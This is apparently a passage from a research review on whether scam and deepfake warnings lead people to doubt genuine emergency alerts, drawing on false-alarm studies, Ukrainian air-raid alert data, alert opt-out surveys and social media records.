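*ShieldUp!* (Roy, G and Mukherjee, 2025) reports a trial in which 3,000 people in India judged five scam scenarios and five genuine ones. Beforehand, one group spent about 15 minutes on a mobile game that exposes scammers' tricks, such as claiming authority or setting false deadlines. Another group watched ordinary scam-awareness videos and read safety tips, and a control group played an unrelated game. The researchers tested the two trained groups again 21 days later.

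Right after the training, both the game and the ordinary awareness material had made people more sceptical of some genuine offers, though this effect faded over time. The extra scepticism may matter little for offers of work or refunds, but it would matter more if people applied it to emergency alerts, which also come from an authority and demand quick action. The game includes advice to verify claims through official channels, so a player who remembers all of its advice would check a real alert before dismissing it. The extra scepticism may also be avoidable, since Roy and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which similar training improved scam detection without harming trust.

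*SoK* (2022), a review of studies on who falls for phishing emails, describes an experiment in which people treated more emails as phishing when the consequences of being fooled were worse. Under the threshold formula given earlier, this extra suspicion is sensible for email but would be a mistake with an evacuation order. According to the review, some beliefs about phishing also make people suspicious of almost all email.

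Employers could measure this harm over months instead of minutes. *Employee risk recognition and reporting of malicious elicitations* describes a training trial with 72 employees of MITRE, a non-profit research organisation that works for the US government. For 12 months after the training, researchers tracked whether staff reported harmless networking messages as well as malicious ones. Researchers running a similar trial could send a genuine but unexpected safety message from the employer, then record how many people report it as a scam and how long the others take to respond.

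### Real messages among many scams

Outside experiments, some people receive so many scams that they can't examine each message. In *International Students and Scams*, Zhang, Arunasalam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 48 foreign students in the United States and interviewed nine of them. About half had received scams by text, half by email and nearly half by phone. Almost a quarter described a scammer posing as a government body, which is especially frightening for people whose right to stay depends on their visas.

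These students often can't ignore unknown senders, because one may be a landlord or employer. They also don't always know what a genuine official American message looks like. One student marked everything as junk and so lost genuine messages. Another was waiting for a real message about a new Social Security number when a fake one arrived at a university email address. The student believed it, and the scammer took over the account.

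The study can't show how common either mistake is, because it had only nine interviewees, all from Asia, and the researchers chose people who had engaged with a scammer. Zhang and colleagues also asked about scams, not emergency alerts, but their findings suggest that people new to a country could have trouble with both, since they know less about what official messages normally ask for.

### Calling back and family code words

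Households are usually advised to hang up and call back on a number they already have, or to agree on a family code word. With either method, people don't have to judge whether the voice is real, which the listening studies show they do badly. *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* (Xavier, 2025) explains that calling back works because a criminal who fakes a voice on one line would also have to control a separate channel, such as the relative's own phone. A code word is a similar check because, although the caller says it on the same line, the family agreed on it earlier through a channel the caller did not choose.

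Usually the only drawback of calling a bank back is the time it takes to get through. If the call was real and a thief is emptying the account, that delay could cost the customer money, though the bank can often freeze the payment before speaking to them. A mother who gets an emergency call from her daughter can check it in a minute if the daughter answers her own phone. In a real emergency the daughter may not answer, because her phone may be broken or out of charge and she may be calling from a stranger's, so an unanswered call is not proof of a scam. If someone else is in the house, that person can try the daughter's number, or her friends, while the mother keeps the caller talking.

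A code word takes seconds, but a frightened person may forget it, and a nurse who calls on her behalf won't know it. Suppose a real daughter remembers the word 80 percent of the time and a scammer guesses it 1 percent of the time. If her mother thinks there is an even chance that the call is real, hearing the right word should make her about 99 percent sure. If the caller can't give the word, there is still about a 17 percent chance that the call is real. That chance rises to about 65 percent if the mother was already 90 percent sure, perhaps because her daughter was driving home that night. The right word is therefore much stronger evidence that a call is real than a missing word is that it's fake. A family that agrees on a word should also agree on what to do when someone forgets it, such as asking about a shared memory that isn't online.

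There is little evidence on how often people do any of this. In a survey of 100 people, *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory* (2026) found that 83 percent would pause and verify through an official or known channel when a message was urgent, secretive or asked for payment. But they gave these answers when nobody was pressing them. Bhatti and colleagues cite research on phone scams in which people often complied even after voicing suspicion.

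In *Essential, Yet Overlooked*, Oommen and Sharma (2026) interviewed 16 blind and low-vision Americans about proving their identity to government services. One described a family that adopted code words after receiving fake emergency calls. The phone is the main channel some participants can use, so advice to check a website or video-call the person may leave them with no way to verify a call. Institutions that stop trusting voices can also shut out people who rely on the phone. In early 2025 the US Social Security Administration removed phone-based identity checks for many services and sent people to online checks or its offices. It exempted some benefit applications after disability advocates objected.

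Calling back also works less well for a town than for a family. If 5,000 households each called the county for two minutes to confirm an evacuation order, the county would need about 167 people to answer them all within an hour. Most callers would hear a busy tone, and some might wrongly conclude that the order was fake. A recorded message that many people can hear at once, or a web page with the current alerts, would let them check without waiting for someone to answer.

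## How people respond to real emergency alerts

The experiments described so far measured what people believed about a video, a headline or a voice. Disaster researchers study what people did after a real siren or phone alert, and one team tracked millions of phones. Most of this work dates from before the public heard much about deepfakes, so it shows how people treat official messages when hardly anyone suspects a fake.

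### From alert to action

An alert helps only if people receive it, understand it, believe it, see that it applies to them and decide what to do. They usually check with someone before acting. *Milling and Public Warnings* (Wood, Mileti and colleagues, 2017) measures how people respond to a warning using the steps from understanding to checking.

Deepfake warnings are mainly relevant to whether people believe an alert, but people can fail to respond for reasons other than disbelief. Some don't receive the alert in time. Black and Ashley (2011), in *The Relationship between Tornadic and Nontornadic Convective Wind Fatalities and Warnings*, cite a review from 2000 which found that automated phone calls or special radios could alert about 90 percent of people within about ten minutes, compared with 40 percent for sirens and 10 percent for the news media.

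Some people believe an alert but think it is for someone else. *Comprehensive Testing of Imminent Threat Public Messages for Mobile Devices* (Bean, Liu and colleagues, 2014) reports a survey of people in Boulder, Colorado, after a severe flood. More than a quarter of those who had received an alert on their phones did not think it was meant for them. The alerts used the phrase "in this area", which didn't tell people whether their own street was in danger.

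*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) reports on four online surveys of about 4,160 adults in the southeastern United States in 2016, in which respondents who had not acted on a tornado alert gave their reasons. The most common reason, given by 1,341 people, was that they didn't think the storm was a threat. Only 459 said they didn't believe the alert was accurate, and most of those probably meant that the forecast was wrong, not that somebody had faked it. Researchers today therefore can't assume that people who stayed home after an alert thought it was fake.

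### Checking before deepfakes

People looked for confirmation before acting on emergency messages even before there were warnings about deepfakes. Bean and colleagues called this checking a long-standing observation in 2014. In Boulder, about a third of people were following local media before the first phone alert, and almost half were doing so within 15 minutes of it. Some of them were following instructions, since the standard flood alert at the time told people to check local media.

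The best-known example is from Hawaii. At 8:08 a.m. on 13 January 2018, a state agency mistakenly sent an alert to phones across the state, saying that a ballistic missile was on its way and that people should seek shelter immediately. The University of Georgia's *Don't panic* reports that most people in a later survey had looked for more information instead of seeking shelter at once. Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms* describes neighbours conferring in their driveways and people noticing that they couldn't hear any air-raid sirens. Those who went online usually found reassurance sooner, some of them from a congresswoman's posts. The official correction came 38 minutes after the alert.

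The word "deepfake" was only a few months old at the time. If the same survey after a missile alert today found that most people checked the alert before acting, that would not be a change. To blame deepfake warnings, researchers would have to show that people now check for longer, or that more of them disregard an alert they can't confirm.

The missile alert in Hawaii was a mistake, so people who checked it got the right answer. If it had been real, a missile could have arrived while they stood in their driveways.

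### What shortens the checking

People check emergency alerts against other sources partly because the alerts leave things out. Bean and colleagues tested messages of 90 characters (the limit for American phone alerts at the time), 140 characters and 1,380 characters in eight experiments, along with interviews and focus groups. The longest messages worked best. Wood and colleagues also found that longer warnings made people less inclined to search for more information and confirm what they had read.

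The parts of a message that did the most to reduce checking were the instruction, which says what to do and how, and the description of the hazard, which gives the reason. Naming the sender helped people understand and believe the shorter messages, and a local agency that people recognise may work better than a distant one. Alerts confused people by giving the time the message expired instead of when to start acting.

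A map helped if it marked the recipient's position as well as the danger zone, but made things worse if it left out the recipient's position.

In Boulder, people's fear was unrelated to how long they delayed. Officials can therefore probably write calm alerts without slowing people's response, and calm wording would also help with people who have learned to distrust emotional language.

In *Content Mapping*, Sutton, Walpole and colleagues report that a large majority of American phone alerts omit at least one of five recommended elements: source, hazard, place, time and instruction. They showed people alerts about a wildfire or a chemical release, either complete or with one element missing. The effect of an omission depended on the hazard, so an agency can't safely drop the same element from every alert.

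Missing details in an alert could matter more once people worry about fakes, though no experiment has tested this. Someone who reads "Evacuate now" with no sender's name can't look up the sender, so a real alert of that kind is hard to tell from a scam.

People in Boulder who received an alert with a web link began checking the media and avoided flooded areas sooner than people whose alerts had no link. But people who avoid tapping links in unexpected messages, as anti-fraud campaigns advise, would lose the time the link saves. An agency could include in its alerts a short web address that residents already know and can type themselves, which would be slower than tapping a link but safer.

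### What people learn from false alarms

People who have experienced a false alarm have a reason to doubt the next alert. Carnation, a town of just over 2,000 people in Washington State, lies below a 200-foot dam. In July 2020 a loudspeaker announced that the dam had failed, and people fled, blocking the roads, until they learned that a crew working on the system had set it off by accident. Nautilus counted eight false alarms there in four years. One resident, Collienne Becker, said that if the siren sounded again she would wait and try to find out whether it was real. The mayor drove to the evacuation site each time and found that nobody else was coming.

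Every alarm in the Carnation case was false, so the case doesn't show whether residents would ignore a real one. Tornado warnings provide better evidence because they are frequent and about three-quarters of them are false.

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, used records of tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 to compare parts of the United States with higher and lower false-alarm rates. According to Black and Ashley, the main result was that a tornado was expected to kill 12 to 29 percent more people and injure 13 to 32 percent more where the recent local false-alarm rate was one standard deviation higher. The comparison allowed for differences such as the tornado's strength and how much warning people had.

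Simmons and Sutter acknowledge that they counted casualties and had no direct evidence of how people responded to the warnings. The recorded false-alarm rate also depends on whether anyone sees the tornado. Black and Ashley note that warnings outnumber reported tornadoes in the mid-South, where many tornadoes strike at night and forests and hills hide them. Tornadoes are also deadlier at night, when people are asleep. A place could therefore have both a high recorded false-alarm rate and many deaths even if nobody had grown complacent. Statistical adjustment can correct for this only as far as the records allow.

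For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues telephoned 804 people between 2008 and 2010 and asked what they had done during recent severe weather. The calls came within weeks of 17 weather events, most of them real tornadoes. People in counties with higher official false-alarm rates were less likely to have taken protective action. Calculated from the published figures, the odds of acting were about 18 percent lower where the false-alarm rate was ten percentage points higher. If 75 of every 100 people would have acted at the lower rate, about 71 would have acted at the higher one.

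The same people had little idea how often warnings were false alarms. Almost two-thirds put the frequency at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale, although more than half the warnings were false in most of their counties. Their estimates didn't predict what they did, either. Only 11 percent of the sampled households responded, and all were reached on landlines, so respondents were older and whiter than the populations of their counties.

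Lim and colleagues found that in the Southeast, a county's official false alarm rate did not predict whether people said they had acted on a warning. People who thought false alarms were common were slightly more likely to say they had acted, and a ten-point increase on the scale of perceived false alarms was associated with about 8 percent higher odds. Fifty-eight percent of participants said a false alarm would make them more likely to listen to future warnings and follow the directions, while 38 percent said they would second-guess them. Participants' strongest feelings after a false alarm were relief and gratitude.

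Several earlier studies of hurricanes and floods also found that false alarms had little or no effect on behavior. But other studies that Lim and colleagues review found that false alarms lowered trust in the National Weather Service, or that people who perceived more false alarms were less likely to shelter.

### False alarms in the laboratory

Laboratory experiments let researchers control how often an alarm is false. In the early 1980s the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz warned people that they would receive painful electric shocks, then cancelled the shocks. He found that each cancelled threat made the next one less credible.

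In an online experiment described in Nautilus, Katharina Hembach-Stunden and colleagues (2023) gave people points to spend on protection over ten simulated seasons. People whose forecasts often warned of extreme weather that never came spent less on protection than people with more accurate forecasts. People whose forecasts often missed extreme weather spent more, whether the forecast was for danger or safety, because they had stopped trusting forecasts of safe weather.

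Even laboratory results are mixed. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, people watching road scenes ignored the warning sounds whether these were fairly reliable or not. The paper also reviews driving-simulator studies in which people obeyed warnings about equally often at different false-alarm rates. Insurance Journal's *How 'Crying Wolf' in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) presented a winter weather experiment by LeClerc and Joslyn as evidence that false alarms do harm, while Lim and colleagues cite the same experiment for the finding that lowering the false-alarm rate did not significantly improve compliance. Both descriptions could be fair if false alarms do some harm but modest improvements in accuracy don't undo it.

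### Air-raid alerts in Ukraine

The best evidence of what people do when they receive an alert comes from the war in Ukraine. In *Public response to government alerts saves lives during Russian invasion of Ukraine*, Van Dijcke, Wright and Polyak (2023) studied 3,256 air-raid alerts between March and September 2022, using location records from about 17 million mobile devices, roughly 60 percent of those in the country. For each alert, they compared how far people moved in the ten minutes before and the thirty minutes after.

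People's movement increased sharply as soon as an alert sounded. This response was strong in the first four months but much weaker from July to September. Van Dijcke and colleagues tested three explanations for the decline.

The decline does not seem to come from people learning to hide nearby instead of running to a distant shelter. Phones initially recorded a drop in altitude soon after alerts, a sign of people going underground, but that drop had shrunk to about zero by the end. Sheltering at home behind two walls did not explain the decline either, because the response weakened almost identically among people who were already out of the house.

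Van Dijcke and colleagues found that people's response to alerts weakened about equally in places with more and fewer recent false alarms. This suggests that noticing false alarms was not the main reason the response weakened.

The third explanation was fatigue. Early in the war, people who had spent a long time under alert in the previous three weeks responded much like everyone else, but later they responded less. Van Dijcke and colleagues conclude that time spent under alert was wearing people down.

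The alerts prevented an estimated 1,269 to 1,617 civilian casualties, equal to 35 to 45 percent of the number that occurred. If people had kept responding as they did at first, another 8 to 15 percent of the recorded casualties might have been avoided. These estimates assume that the early link between movement and safety held throughout, which is hard to verify.

Something other than fatigue could also explain the data. Each alert covered a whole region, so even when a missile came, it was very unlikely to hit a particular building. People could have learned this from months of survival, and a regional false-alarm rate would not reflect that low individual risk. Phone data can't distinguish between these explanations because they record people's movements but not their reasons.

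On days when the government also issued nationwide warnings about credible intelligence of Russian attacks, people responded about 50 percent more strongly to alerts than they did to similar alerts on other days in the same period. These warnings came around commemorations such as Independence Day, when people may have been more afraid anyway. Still, the result suggests that a second official message with a specific reason can make people who have tired of alerts respond more strongly again, the opposite of what we would expect if they had stopped trusting the government.

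### Why the results conflict

The studies disagree partly because they measured different things.

| Study | Measure of false alarms | Measure of response | Effect of more false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simmons and Sutter | Official local rate | Tornado deaths and injuries | More of both |
| Trainor and colleagues | Official county rate | Actions reported within weeks | Less action |
| Trainor and colleagues | People's own estimate | Actions reported within weeks | No clear effect |
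| Lim and colleagues | Official county rate | Actions recalled later | No clear effect |
| Lim and colleagues | People's own estimate | Actions recalled later | Slightly more action |
| Hembach-Stunden and colleagues | Rate set by the researchers | Points spent on protection | Less protection |
| Van Dijcke and colleagues | Recent local rate | Movement of phones | No clear effect |

The official false alarm rate for tornado warnings is almost unrelated to the rate people perceive. Lim and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.01 between the two, and their participants put the rate at 39 percent when it averaged about 87 percent. One reason is that nobody tells the public afterwards that a warning was false. Another is that people mean different things by "false alarm". In Trainor and colleagues' survey, 41 percent described it as a reasonable warning of something that then didn't happen,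 35 percent as a warning without good cause, and 7 percent as a test or malfunction. A family that sheltered from a violent storm with no tornado may therefore not count the warning as a false alarm.

Trainor and colleagues' result is puzzling because it isn't obvious how the false alarm rate could change what people do if they don't know it. People may sense roughly how high the rate is without being able to report it, as someone can learn to ignore a faulty smoke detector without counting how often it goes off. Or counties with many false alarms may differ in some other way that discourages people from sheltering. The survey doesn't show which explanation is right.

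Sample size probably doesn't explain the conflict with Lim and colleagues' results. Based on a calculation from their published results, a ten-point rise in the official false-alarm rate could have cut the odds of acting by at most about 6 percent, far less than the 18 percent in the earlier survey. However, Trainor and colleagues asked about a warning from the past few weeks, while Lim and colleagues asked about a past tornado that people may have remembered badly. About 30 percent of the people in the later surveys also lived in counties where every tornado warning in five years had been false, which left few places with accurate warnings for comparison.

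People who perceive more false alarms may take more action because acting on warnings makes them notice the false ones. Someone who goes to the basement at every warning will remember each time that nothing came, while someone who ignores warnings won't have noticed.

What people say they will do is weaker evidence still. Most of Lim and colleagues' participants said they would take the next warning seriously, which is easy to say in a survey. Laboratory experiments have a different weakness, because feedback comes faster than in real life. Hembach-Stunden's participants saw ten outcomes in a row and could quickly learn how bad their forecasts were, whereas a household may wait years between warnings.

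Together, these studies make it likely that false alarms do some harm, but unlikely that one or two of them make most people ignore the next alert. How officials explain false alarms also seems to matter, since people distinguish a sensible warning from a careless one. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts*, a paper on volcano warnings, argues that compliance falls most when people take alerts as yes-or-no predictions that keep failing, and that being open about uncertainty can preserve credibility. Beaty wants authorities to announce the end of a danger as deliberately as its start, which would also give them a chance to explain a false alarm. Corrections vary a lot in speed: Rozdilsky and Baldasaro, in *False alerts — like the one sent during the Greater Los Angeles wildfires*, note that officials took 22 minutes to correct the Los Angeles alert but 108 minutes to correct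 a false nuclear alert in Ontario in 2020.

### Warnings from an AI

People may also doubt a warning because AI produced it, even if nobody is trying to deceive them. *Public responses to disaster warnings from government versus AI* reports two online experiments with 599 residents of China. Participants trusted government warnings more than AI warnings, and trusted the message most when both sources agreed. When the two conflicted, participants tended to follow the higher-level warning, partly because they expected to regret ignoring it.

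That last result is encouraging because it agrees with the earlier calculation for evacuation orders. By this rule, a person who reads an evacuation order and then hears from a chatbot that the danger is over would evacuate. But the participants only imagined the disaster, and all of them lived in one country.

Adding AI warnings to human ones may help less than officials hope. In *Mismatch between warning information and protective behavior*, Bian and colleagues (2025) ran a survey experiment with 619 people in China. Warnings from experts and from AI each affected how people prepared for disasters, but their combined effect was smaller than the sum of their separate effects. Bian and colleagues attribute this to information fatigue. The effect of the AI warnings also varied with people's education.

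In both projects, the forecaster was openly identified as an AI. A deepfake imitates a human official and hides its origin, so low trust in AI forecasts doesn't show that people would reject a sheriff's genuine video. That low trust does suggest that an agency should put its own name first on an alert that software helped write.

### Do false alarms and deepfake warnings cause the same kind of doubt?

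False alarms are the closest thing to a measured case of people learning to doubt official alerts. Whether deepfake warnings have similar effects depends on how similar the two kinds of doubt are.

Both kinds of doubt can have the same effect on someone deciding whether to leave. In the earlier flood calculation, either kind changes the decision only of people for whom leaving was barely worthwhile. Both might also matter most when they are recent, since Simmons and Sutter looked at recent local false alarms, and in the American follow-up, warnings about misinformation no longer affected belief within a week.

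Someone who suspects that an emergency order is fake can confirm within a minute on the county's website that it is genuine. If she doubts the forecast behind the order, the website will only repeat that forecast. Doubt about fakes should therefore lead mainly to checking, and doubt about forecasts to inaction. Trainor and colleagues' results fit the prediction about forecasts. In counties with more false alarms, people were less likely to shelter, look for more information or protect their property.

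Carnation is an exception. Its sirens went off because of faults and mistakes rather than failed predictions of disaster, so residents ask whether an alarm is real, much as they would with a suspected fake. Becker said she would wait and find out. If doubt about deepfakes resembles anything in this research, it probably resembles Becker's doubt, and the remedy is a fast and reliable way to check whether an alert is real.

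Deepfake warnings should weaken trust in emergency alerts less than false alarms do. People experience a false alarm themselves, on the same siren or phone they will have to trust next time, and they may lose a night's sleep or a day's work. A deepfake warning usually describes a video or phone call that involved somebody else. But the doubt it causes may be harder to repair, because an agency can apologise for a false alarm and fix the siren but can't announce that fakes no longer exist.

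Some evidence suggests that warnings can reduce trust in accurate information more than exposure to misinformation does. In *Misinformation does not reduce trust in accurate search results*, people who saw misinformation among their search results trusted the accurate results as much as before. A banner warning about the reputation of sources lowered their average trust in accurate results from 2.72 to 2.47, while Google's milder notice that results were changing quickly had no effect. Tulin and colleagues also found a small shift towards doubt after teaching people about AI. Neither experiment tested emergency alerts, which people may need to act on urgently, unlike search results.

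Politicians can lead people to doubt that a warning is necessary or that it is genuine. In April 2026 forecasters issued a red warning for much of New Zealand's North Island as a former tropical cyclone approached on an uncertain track. Victoria University of Wellington's *As communities face more frequent hazard warnings, we need better systems* (2026) describes a local mayor who refused to join neighbouring councils in declaring an emergency and suggested that the country was becoming "woke" about such declarations. After a few storms that missed, a resident who hears this may dismiss the next warning without thinking about AI. A politician could just as easily call the warning a deepfake.

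No published experiment appears to have combined a deepfake warning with an emergency alert, but Hembach-Stunden's design could be adapted to do so. Participants would respond to a series of alerts with real money at stake, and researchers would vary how many were false alarms and whether participants had first heard a deepfake warning. Before each decision, participants could spend a little time checking the alert on an official page. If the warning made people check more but protect themselves just as often, the only harm would be delay, which an agency could reduce by making the page faster. If the warning made people protect themselves less even after checking, or do nothing without checking, deepfake warnings would be as harmful as repeated false alarms, and the harm would probably be harder to correct.

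## Surveys and social media records of doubt about genuine material

Until researchers test deepfake warnings and emergency alerts together, surveys could ask people whether they have ever mistaken a real message for a fake. Pollsters often ask whether people worry about fakes and whether they could spot one, but they don't seem to have asked whether people have ignored a genuine call or alert because they thought AI had made it. Social media records offer closer evidence, because they show people calling real footage fake, but they cover only those who post.

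### Worry about fakes and confidence in spotting them

In AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), 47 percent of American adults said they were more concerned than excited about how AI will affect the way they get information, and 11 percent were more excited. Thirty-seven percent found it difficult to know whether information they encounter is true. AI may not be the cause of this difficulty, since 43 percent also had trouble with the much older problem of working out whether election candidates were telling the truth. AP-NORC, a polling centre that the Associated Press runs with the research organisation NORC, questioned 1,036 people between 29 July and 10 August 2026.

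The share of Americans counted as confident in spotting fakes depends heavily on whether the middle answer is included. Verasight's *Seven-in-ten Americans feel confident spotting AI-generated videos* reports a survey from 14 to 20 November 2025 in which 1,000 American adults rated their ability to recognise AI-generated videos on a five-step scale. The seven in ten include 26 percent who chose the middle step, "somewhat confident". Only 45 percent chose "fairly" or "completely". EMARKETER's *Consumers doubt AI content, raising brand trust stakes* reports a similar share, with 44 percent of American social media users telling the technology site CNET that they were confident of identifying AI photos and videos.

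People can also believe that AI helped to write a news story and still accept the story as true. In a poll by Talker Research, Americans guessed that half of the news stories they come across online contain something made by AI, but this guess doesn't measure disbelief. World paid for the poll. It offers a way to prove online that one is human, so it gains when people worry about AI-made content.

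An earlier British survey suggests that people can worry about deepfakes and still trust online recordings. Sippy, Enock and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,403 UK adults between 31 May and 5 June 2024 for *Behind the Deepfake*. More than nine in ten were concerned that deepfakes could increase distrust in information, and most were not confident that they could detect one. Yet most also said they trusted online audio and video to be genuine. A poll showing worry about deepfakes is therefore not enough to show that people have stopped believing real recordings.

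### What people say they do when unsure

An undated YouGov survey of more than 1,000 Americans, described in ZINE's *A Report on AI Content Detection & Reality*, comes closest to measuring doubt. It asked what people do when they can't tell whether online material is AI or real. Fifty-two percent said they search to verify it, 23 percent ignore it and move on, 12 percent assume it is fake and 2 percent assume it is real.

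The survey question was only about material that people already found questionable, so the figures don't support ZINE's conclusion that Americans now assume "fake" by default. In terms of truth-default theory, respondents had stopped presuming that this material was true before they were surveyed. The survey also doesn't show how much of the material was genuine.

The 23 percent who move on may matter more in an emergency than the 12 percent who assume the material is fake. Someone who scrolls past an evacuation order because they can't tell whether it is real stays at home, just like someone who thinks it is a hoax.

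The share of people who check is probably lower than the 52 percent who say they do. A third of the people in the survey said they met such material every day, and ZINE doubts that half the country takes the time to investigate it. CNET reports an even higher figure, with 72 percent of social media users saying they try to find out whether an image or video is real. Checking sounds responsible, so people are likely to claim it more often than they do it. Some of those who don't check may simply believe what they see, which does no harm when the message is genuine, while others may ignore it. A survey can't separate these groups without a record of what people did.

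### Emergency alerts

British surveys show growing awareness of emergency alerts but provide little evidence about trust in them. In the Cabinet Office's *UK Public Survey of Risk Perception, Resilience and Preparedness 2026* (2026), conducted from 27 February to 11 May 2026, 74 percent of 10,791 adults said they knew of the government's alert service, up from 63 percent a year earlier. A national test that set off phones across the country on 7 September 2025, between the two surveys, probably explains much of the rise. When YouGov (2025) asked 5,201 adults the next day whether they had received the test alert, about 80 percent apparently had.

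The Cabinet Office question described the alerts as "text messages", which they are not. Someone who thinks they are may expect an alert to arrive in the same inbox as parcel scam texts.

The 2025 survey also asked people whether they had acted on the advice in a previous alert, but the Cabinet Office dropped this question in 2026. Some users of the statistics had worried that the result would be misleading, because a person might not have needed to act, or might have acted before the alert came. A follow-up question asking why people had not acted would have met this fair objection, and could also have shown how many thought the alert was fake.

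The United States has a much better survey of people who switch alerts off. The federal office behind the alert system commissioned it to see how well the 2023 national test had reached the public, according to RAND's *Alerting the Nation* (2024). The survey had 80,171 respondents, according to *Désactiver les alertes d'urgence sans fil* (2026) by Douvinet, Cain and Jaffrezic, who know of no other study that has measured how many people opt out.

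Intersec's *The Silent Cell Broadcast Opt-Outs* reports that about 17.5 percent of American adults had switched off at least one type of alert. The figure was 29.5 percent in Texas and below 5 percent in six states, and it tended to be higher where the authorities sent more alerts about abducted children. A person who has silenced abduction alerts may still get tornado warnings. National alerts are the only type that people can't block, and FEMA, the federal emergency agency, says they have been sent only as tests.

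Sutton and Wood (2025), in *Opting Out*, analysed interviews with emergency managers and written answers from managers and the public. They trace warning fatigue, which can lead people to opt out, to how often alerts come, how relevant they are and what they say. Douvinet and colleagues add false alarms, the frightening sound, and alerts that reach phones outside the danger zone. They also describe what different countries count as an emergency. Romania, for example, sent 7,158 alerts in 2023 and 2024, 85 percent of them about bears.

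Neither list includes fear of fakes, which is some evidence that it isn't a major reason for opting out. The evidence is weak because Sutton and Wood set out to study excessive alerting, so the people they asked had little reason to mention AI, and the large American survey dates from 2023, before the FBI's warnings about fake messages claiming to be from senior officials.

Two of the researchers behind that survey discussed it on a podcast, The Alerting Authority's *Do Alerts Really Work?*. Opt-outs were almost three times as common among people who got their phones through subsidy programmes for poorer households. They were also more common among younger adults. The researchers suspect that something about people's experience of alerts, such as trust or the burden of receiving them, is putting them off, but they stress that these are correlations and the reasons are unknown.

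Opting out is in one way worse than doubt, because someone who has silenced a type of alert never sees those alerts and can't check them.

Surveys of trust in alerts usually measure confidence that the system works. *Wireless emergency alerts* surveyed 1,056 people just after the 2021 national test and found that a substantial number trusted the American system to work properly. More respondents thought the heading "National Alert" would signal trustworthy information than thought the same of "Presidential Alert", possibly because the second brings a particular politician to mind. The Independent reported that polls in February and June 2025 found high confidence in the National Weather Service, but both came before the July floods in Texas that killed more than 100 people. None of these results shows how many people would mistake a genuine alert for a forgery.

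Some people suspect alerts for reasons that have nothing to do with AI. FEMA has had to deny that they install malware on phones.

### Real footage that people call fake

The best-known record of such doubt comes from the war in Ukraine. In *Do Deepfake Videos Undermine our Epistemic Trust?*, Twomey, Ching and colleagues (2023) collected 4,869 tweets that discussed deepfakes between 1 January and 1 August 2022 and sorted them by theme. Much of the misinformation in the tweets came from people calling real media deepfakes. According to a summary by Lero, the Irish software research centre where the team worked, some users had stopped trusting any footage of the war, and others had worked deepfakes into conspiracy theories. Twomey told Gizmodo that people used "deepfake" as "a buzzword to attack people online" (*Wartime Deepfakes Really Are Blurring Reality, First Major Study Finds*).

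The data included only tweets about deepfakes, so it left out people who watched a clip of a shelled apartment block, believed it and had no reason to mention deepfakes. The tweets show that people dismissed genuine footage and how they talked about it, but not what share of viewers did so. People who argue about a war on Twitter are also unlikely to resemble the public.

People used the word "deepfake" loosely. Even Lero's examples of deepfakes include video game footage that people passed off as real footage of a heroic fighter pilot, although it was not a deepfake.

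Twomey and colleagues warn that efforts to raise awareness "may undermine trust in legitimate videos", and they ask governments and news media to weigh that risk. The experiments on warnings give this claim some support, but the tweets can't, because nobody knows which users had seen a warning. Talk of deepfakes grew in the weeks before the invasion, while commentators were in effect warning of deepfakes by speculating that Vladimir Putin would use faked video as a pretext. It peaked between 14 and 16 March, around the time when fake videos of Volodymyr Zelensky surrendering and Putin announcing peace began to attract attention. The warnings and the fakes circulated within weeks of each other, so either could have made users suspicious.

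The only later count comes from WITNESS, a human rights organisation whose rapid response force has forensic experts examine suspicious clips. WITNESS's *Public Comment to OSB on the Role of Generative AI in Elections* (2026), submitted that May, reports that about a third of the cases were authentic media that political actors or confused audiences had called AI-generated. Sam Gregory, its director, gave the same figure that March in WITNESS's *IFRC World Disasters Report 2026* (2026), but described those cases as people flatly denying that an event had happened. The difference matters because the liar's dividend refers to what politicians gain by lying about a recording, not to viewers' confusion.

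This third is a share of disputed clips, and most genuine footage is never disputed. Journalists and fact-checkers bring the force content they already suspect, according to WITNESS's *Our Work on AI*. The number of clips may also be small, because an earlier report drew on just over 40 real cases, according to WITNESS's *New Global Benchmark Sets Standard for Truly Effective AI Detection*, and a third of 40 is about 13. There is no comparable figure from earlier years, so we cannot tell whether the share is rising.

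Gregory also describes ways doubt spreads without any warning about deepfakes. Someone makes an AI meme of a real protest, others share the meme as a photograph, and people who spot the fake conclude that the protest never took place. Or someone uses AI to sharpen a genuine picture, and a detection tool then flags it.

Detection tools can themselves create a lot of false suspicion. Gregory puts their accuracy at 85 to 90 percent in the best conditions. In the earlier mix of 950 genuine items and 50 fakes, a tool that is right 90 percent of the time would correctly flag 45 fakes and wrongly flag 95 genuine items. Someone who posts one of those wrong results spreads a false claim even though they checked the item, as media literacy campaigns ask.

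### Separating warnings from other causes

Even if surveys showed growing doubt about genuine messages, deepfake warnings would be only one possible cause. Another is the increase in fakes. Gregory says that within about a year, AI-generated content went from a small part of what fact-checkers handle to potentially a majority in the Middle East conflicts. Being more suspicious of anonymous war clips is a sensible response to that change.

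Politics may also explain some of the distrust. In the ZINE survey, 63 percent of liberals but only 42 percent of conservatives said they search to verify doubtful content, and conservatives were about twice as likely to ignore it. Both groups have presumably heard much the same warnings, so something else must account for much of the gap. ZINE guesses that it is trust in the media. EMARKETER's *Social platforms overtake news sites, redefining digital media reach* puts trust in news at 25 percent in the United States, where 65 percent of people worry about what is real or fake online. EMARKETER directly links the two figures, but politicians' years of attacks on the press could have caused both.

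Weariness can also look like doubt. Nearly two-thirds of adults told AP-NORC that they had tuned out political news because of fatigue or overload. In Britain, among people who remembered where they had seen advice on preparing for emergencies, the share who said they acted on it fell from 63 to 56 percent between 2025 and 2026. The Cabinet Office had meanwhile changed the list of sources that people could choose from, so the two groups may not be comparable and the fall may not be due to AI.

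A panel study, which interviews the same people several times, could do better. It would have to record separately which warnings and which fakes each person had seen, and how much they trusted the government and the press before the study began. People remember the warnings and fakes they have seen badly. Sippy and colleagues partly corrected for this by asking about five invented deepfakes alongside six real ones and using the difference to estimate true recall. A panel study could likewise ask about a warning campaign that never ran and an alert that nobody sent.

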